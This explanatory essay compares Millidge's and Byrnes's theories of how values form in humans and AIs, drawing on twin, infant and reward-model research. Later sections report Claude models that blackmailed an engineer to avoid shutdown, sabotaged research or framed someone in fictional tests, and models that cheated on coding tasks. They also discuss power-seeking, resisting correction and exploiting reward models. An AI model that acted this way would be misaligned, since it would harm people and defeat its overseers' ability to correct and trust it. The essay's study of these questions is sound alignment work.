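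Kandler (2016) also included parents. Its sample was 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, with 388 mothers and 249 fathers, who rated themselves on eight core values. Children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes, and most of the variation came from influences that family members did not share. These results count somewhat against Millidge's suggestion that parents instil values by teaching them, but he also gives a large role to the wider culture, which the study did not isolate.

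Trust is one social attitude that does not fit the pattern. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014) studied 1,012 twins and relatives and found almost no genetic influence on it (*Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*). The method also has weaknesses. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, if parents pass on culture at the same rate as genes, some models cannot distinguish the two without data on adopted or fostered children. The opposite error can arise because people often marry someone with similar attitudes. This can make fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formula assumes, so that *A* comes out too low. A study of conservatism described in *Missing compared to what?* therefore benefits from including spouses.

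Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and still believes that people learn their desires from scratch. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he explains that people inherit different reward functions and spend their lives discovering what suits them. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, but doesn't think he has a gene for each. He guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

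This also answers Miller's point that many traits become more heritable with age, which Miller thought shard theory could not explain. Byrnes imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She cannot adopt these ideas if she has a sheltered childhood and never hears them, but by adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she is more likely to have found them. Her parents have limited power to prevent this. Byrnes suggests that a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might reward herself 3,000 times a day, while her parents praise her only a few times, often for the wrong thing.

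Heritability concerns differences within a population, so it is little help in explaining where the population's values came from. A value can remain strongly heritable while culture greatly shifts its average. Gallup found that Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. Byrnes mentions this change as evidence that adults continue to learn, but it also supports Millidge's view, since American genes had hardly changed.

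A heritable value also does not need its own drive. As one of Byrnes's readers observed, someone born small and weak has good reasons to fear aggressive people, and might learn to be anxious for those reasons alone. Miller's evidence rules out a theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and the same body, but Pope and Turner do not need to claim that. Millidge still has to explain why only some of the people who hear the same arguments as Ruth become vegetarians, and inherited differences in reward are an obvious part of the answer.

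### What infants and psychopaths can show

Preferences that infants show before they can speak could reveal what people value without help from language. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants the two pushers, 26 out of 28 chose the helper.

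For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the hill experiment and analyzed data from 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the main condition, 49.34% chose the helper. When the object on the hill was inanimate, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance.

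*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a more positive result. Its experiments used a scene with a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Eleven-month-olds looked more at helpers, though the evidence was mixed for characters who behaved inconsistently. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure, but these infants were also older than those in the 37 laboratories.

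The large replication removes one of the best-known arguments for an inborn preference for good behaviour. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes, who thinks that some drives change as people mature, as the sex drive does at puberty. An infant could also have a drive for approval without preferring one character on the hill to another. A positive result would not have refuted Millidge either, because six months of watching people gives a predictive learner plenty to learn from.

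Adults who understand morality but seem not to care about it are more informative. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Later researchers found some differences, so the similarity may be incomplete, but it still suggests that a person can learn what others call wrong without acquiring much motivation to avoid it. Millidge could reply that psychopaths have unusual reward systems, which prevent good and bad ratings from attaching to moral concepts normally. But then innate rewards would be essential to attaching those ratings, a step he describes as relatively easy.

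### Should an AI have drives of its own?

Millidge sees an opportunity in building a mind without a brainstem. Developers need not copy the human drives that often conflict with people's professed values, and they can reward an AI much more consistently than anybody rewards a child, so AIs could "truly be as we say, not as we do". He told a commenter that most of what is dangerous about people comes from innate drives, such as those for status, power and survival, and that developers should leave these out if they can.

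Millidge would therefore concentrate on how the cortex represents and evaluates learned concepts, whereas Byrnes studies the innate reward circuits. Byrnes also thinks innate drives are much of the reason people care about each other. In essays published in November 2025, he described one social drive that makes other people's happiness rewarding and another that makes their approval rewarding. The drive for approval helps people follow norms but also leads them to seek status. If he is right, developers could not simply remove the dangerous drives and keep the benevolent ones. They could not yet copy the useful ones either, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain produces them.

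An AI built without a drive for power might still seek it, since money and influence help with almost any goal. Millidge acknowledges this danger when he discusses less favourable futures. But designers may have options that parents lack. Byrnes imagines programmers who can read an AI's innermost thoughts and reward it whenever its plans are the ones they want. He thinks this would eventually produce an aligned AI without a human childhood, but he calls the necessary skill "magical". One reader of Millidge's essay preferred to avoid childlike AI and instead use a model of a human child to help an inhuman AI understand people.

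Byrnes and Millidge also expected different kinds of AI. In 2023, Byrnes assumed that language models trained with RLHF, which rewards outputs that people rate highly, would stop improving before they could threaten humanity's survival. He assumed researchers would then turn to systems that relied more on reinforcement learning and kept learning while in use. He said that if language models with RLHF did scale to general AI, he would largely agree with Millidge and probably stop studying the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control the basic drives.

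Millidge doubted that he and Byrnes disagreed so much. He expected a language model at the centre of a larger system, trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. In 2025, Byrnes still expected a different kind of system to produce superhuman AI. Language models have become far more capable since their exchange, which favours Millidge's view, but developers have also made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which worried Byrnes. Byrnes's concession applied to models that learned mostly from human text and human ratings, so it is less reassuring about an AI that learns many of its habits from being rewarded for completing tasks.

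Even if designers succeed in leaving the drives out of AI systems, something like them might emerge later. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge discussed how human values might survive among many competing AIs. If the systems that gather the most resources also make the most copies of themselves, competition could favour something like a drive for power even if no designer put it there.

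## Would an AI trained on human text come to act on human values?

Millidge thinks a language model could acquire values in much the same way as Ruth did. His argument has three premises:

1. People learn their value concepts from their culture, mostly by predicting language.
2. A model that learns to predict similar data will form similar concepts.
3. Reward can attach behaviour to these concepts, even when they are remote from any primary reward.

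If all three premises are true, developers can get a model to act on human values by rewarding it in the right way. Human behavior is the evidence for the last premise. Some people spend their lives campaigning against the death penalty or recording a dying language, though evolution attached no reward to either. Millidge admits that researchers do not fully understand how reward leads people to pursue such goals and might be missing something fundamental.

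### What has to go right

The model first needs the right concepts. In 2023, Millidge called this probably the easiest part of alignment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had already learned a great deal about the nuances of human values, and he expected larger models and better data to improve on it.

The model also has to pursue those concepts, and Millidge was most uncertain about this. RLHF achieved it to some extent, but nobody knew how far. The difficulty is credit assignment. Suppose a model tells a customer, politely and in three short paragraphs, that her warranty has expired, and a rater gives the answer a high score. The reward could strengthen a tendency towards honesty, politeness or short paragraphs. Millidge expected the right lesson to become easier to teach as models grew and value concepts became more prominent in them. He also suggested telling the model, in ordinary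 language, why it got the reward.

Finally, the values have to withstand optimisation. An AI that searches for plans its reward model rates highly will also find plans that the reward model rates too highly. A small calculation shows the effect. Let a plan's score be

*S* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is its true value and *E* is the reward model's error, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 on average, but its true value will average only about 2.3. This is a mild case, because the chosen plan is still a good one. If a few plans fool the reward model badly, a longer search is more likely to find one of them, and it may be worthless or harmful. Outsiders optimise against the model too. Some write prompts that get around its training, and Millidge expects others to write persuasive philosophy in favour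 of their own values.

He thought developers would have to solve the problems of pursuit and optimisation very reliably before alignment made an AI safe.

### Is judging easier than doing?

In May 2024, Millidge argued that an AI's alignment is likely to generalise further than its capabilities, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Many people who work on AI safety expect the opposite. They think a more capable AI will reach situations where its skills still work but its good behaviour breaks down.

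Part of his evidence is that developers often make a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, and this works well without much effort. He also appeals to mathematics, where checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. Similarly, children know what they want long before they can get it. And a cautious AI can assume that anything unfamiliar is bad, whereas acting effectively under uncertainty takes skill.

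These reasons vary in strength. The small component works because it draws on everything the large model has learned, so its size is weak evidence of how hard judgement is. Caution is useful when the AI can safely do nothing, but in an unfamiliar emergency, doing nothing may be the worst choice. Slavery is a counterexample to Millidge's claim that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, since many of the people who defended it had the ability to end it.

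Another weakness of the comparison with arithmetic is that factors can be checked by multiplying them, but there is no similar procedure for checking whether a plan is good. Millidge acknowledged that a policy optimising directly against a weaker reward model could exploit that model's errors, and that he did not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts from habit.

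### Understanding without caring

A critic can object that a language model, like Ruth before she read the book, may predict exactly what people would call wrong but have no tendency to avoid it.

Millidge had already distinguished between having the concepts and pursuing them, so this objection does not refute his 2023 essay. It is a stronger objection to the 2024 argument, which is mostly about the ability to judge, because an AI's good judgement protects people only if it controls what the AI does.

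In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes grants that people can have preferences about things they are unable to do. He does not know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he is firmly against making one. If an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation could likewise guide it in situations nobody has foreseen. But Byrnes doubts that the motivation would be robust in an AI that can generate new ideas, select the ones that make sense and keep building on them without human help. Such an AI would keep changing its own options and concepts, and its training might have made it behave well only among the old ones.

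Byrnes illustrates this with a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a sex drive, tests the design in Africa and finds that it works. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. Her humans still have the drives she gave them, but they never wanted to pass on their genes, and their inventions have made the gap between their drives and her goal matter much more. He thinks developers could get a similar surprise from an AI that invents things.

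Evidence can correct an AI's false beliefs but not its values, which favours Byrnes's view. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." An AI with a false belief about a drug will see the drug fail in a trial. If it cares slightly more about pleasing patients than about curing them, no trial will show that preference to be wrong.

One reader replied that Ev had given her humans only a few crude drives, while language models learn from case law, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did. The difference is real, and the argument is close to Millidge's own view. Byrnes answered that observing the models of the time could not settle the matter, because they could not yet learn and accumulate knowledge on their own in the way he had in mind. He leaned towards pessimism but did not think failure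 was certain.

In another exchange, he raised the more basic difficulty that a reward function usually depends on what an AI does, not on why it does it. If developers reward an AI for confessing to bad intentions, it may learn to confess whether or not it has any.

### Does reward start from a blank slate?

In 2023, Millidge's main evidence that reward can attach value to general concepts was ChatGPT's political leaning. The model would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that OpenAI's raters had ever scored such songs, and concluded that the model had learned to associate Democrats with good and Republicans with bad, much as people's good or bad feelings about one concept spread to others. But he had not seen the ratings, and the model could have picked up some of this leaning from text before anyone rated its answers.

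Later research makes that alternative more plausible. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead, and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

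When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma ones did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized and reversed when the question was about the worst thing. In one earlier comparison, the same developer had used the same preference data on both base models, and the highest-ranked answers were variations on "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

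Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original language models before any training on preferences. They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons or more to largely remove it. Reward models trained from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

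Base models affect the final AI in another way as well. In the standard theory of RLHF, training aims at a model whose probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)),

where π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward and β sets how much the reward counts. If the original model thinks one answer is 100 times as likely as another, the less likely answer needs an advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6, in β · *r* to catch up. The original model's leanings therefore enter once through π₀ and again through *r*, since the reward model also began as a language model.

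This supports Millidge's claim that prediction supplies much of the material that reward works on, but it gives less support to the hope that similar data will lead to similar values. Both companies trained their models on huge collections of human writing, yet the models differed over love and freedom. They may well have had the same two concepts and ranked them differently. Their one-word answers are also weak evidence of what either model would do when love and freedom conflict.

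### Can training make a model act on its concepts?

Anthropic found that some of its Claude models misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these dilemmas to compare ways of training a model to behave better.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, containing about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced it to about 1%.

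The researchers also trained a model on a different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment, so it had learned more than how to pass three tests.

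These results fit Millidge's suggestion that developers should tell a model why it got a reward. Most of the experiments trained models to imitate good answers instead of using reward, but Kutasov and colleagues say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do, and much of that text is science fiction. Human writing teaches a model about justice and honesty, but it also teaches it to expect AIs to betray people, a complication that Millidge's essay does not consider. To counter this, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate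 fell from 65% to 19%, and they report that such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

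On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well on most tests, and as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents.

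The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly produced better results than its misaligned ones, and Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19% came from the same test. The remaining conflict is probably not due to a lack of reasons in OpenAI's documents, which also described why the AI had made its choice. The documents, models and later training all differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. But OpenAI's results are evidence against the idea that training a model on descriptions of good conduct is enough to make it behave well.

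Reward worked better in a third study. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) compared two OpenAI models that received the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one model, the researchers replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. They then tested both models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

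The model with the health training did better on 17 of the 19, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one loss. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating.

The reward itself seems to have made the difference. In a related experiment with conversations from many domains, rewarding good conduct significantly improved scores on seven of ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations significantly improved none.

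Millidge's theory roughly predicts that a model that learns to admit uncertainty about medicine will also cheat less at coding, if the reward attached to a general concept like honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues explain this effect similarly, in terms of broad traits or a persona. But the model could instead have learned a general habit of doing what a careful grader would want. That habit would produce many of the same scores, and it might fail when the model has good reason to think nobody is grading.

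The study also tested the models with a prompt telling them to play a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The smaller drop is good evidence of some protection against hostile prompts. The study did not test the harder case of an AI that spends weeks searching for flaws in its own reward model.

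### How much error could people survive?

No training method will give an AI exactly the values its developers have in mind. Millidge describes three scenarios for how much this matters.

In the most benign scenario, an AI's values can differ noticeably from people's, and it will still cooperate and accept correction. More capable models may have clearer concepts of human values, and to a large extent developers would "simply have to just ask for alignment".

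In a more dangerous scenario, nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, so even a small difference in values could lead it to resist correction or try to escape. Millidge thinks people could survive this if they chose training data carefully, monitored their systems closely and kept capabilities well below extremely superhuman levels.

In the worst scenario, any mismatch between an AI's values and human values is fatal. Millidge believes many alignment researchers have this scenario in mind, but he thinks perfect alignment is impossible because people never convey their concepts exactly even to each other, and there is no single coherent set of human values to copy. If this scenario is true, he says, researchers should give up on perfect alignment and work on limiting what AIs can do.

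In 2023, Millidge thought the evidence from language models pointed to one of the first two scenarios. He added that those models were not yet full agents, and that the incentive to seek power would appear mainly in agents. Experiments since then do not show which scenario is right, because seeing a model cheat on a coding test does not show how much damage its values would do if it had real power.

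In a footnote to the LessWrong version of the essay, Millidge limits all of this by assuming that AI progress is fairly slow and that AIs do not rapidly improve themselves. Under those conditions, he thinks people have a moderate chance of surviving even with fairly naive alignment methods. With rapid self-improvement, he thinks methods like his would "almost certainly fail", because it is unclear whether any human values would remain stable as the AI reflected on them and rebuilt itself. This is a large qualification, because the argument no longer covers the situation that worries Byrnes and Yudkowsky most.

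### Obedience or a constitution?

Even if developers could reliably give an AI any values they chose, they would still have to decide which ones. In August 2025, Millidge argued for giving AIs values set out in a public constitution rather than making them simply obey.

Millidge sees the appeal of obedient AIs. If they do only what people tell them, the remaining problem is keeping people from misusing power, and societies have long experience with that. But societies' methods work when a wrongdoer is much weaker than everyone else combined, and whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence might be stronger than everyone else. Millidge also thinks the people most likely to reach that position are unusually ambitious, and that evolved drives for status would make them want others to lose.

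A constitution would at least make the choice of values visible. The public could comment on a draft, and Millidge expects a large and varied group to settle on fairly liberal principles, because narrower ones would not win agreement. He mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the kind of document that could form its core. The constitution would also need an amendment procedure, in case its drafters made mistakes.

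Byrnes gives another reason to want an AI that does more than obey. He points out that governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a catastrophic leak. An AI that only carried out people's wishes would help with this research. To talk people out of the research, the AI would need better judgement than theirs, and its developers would have to get that judgement from somewhere other than current human preferences.

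Millidge wants an AI that can refuse an instruction and asks when it is unsure, but does not intervene uninvited to right wrongs. The people working with it could veto its actions immediately. These safeguards are sensible while nobody knows how well an AI has learned its values, but they give rulers back some of the power that the constitution was supposed to take away. A ruler with a veto could block any action the AI chose to take, even though they could not make it do what it refused to do.
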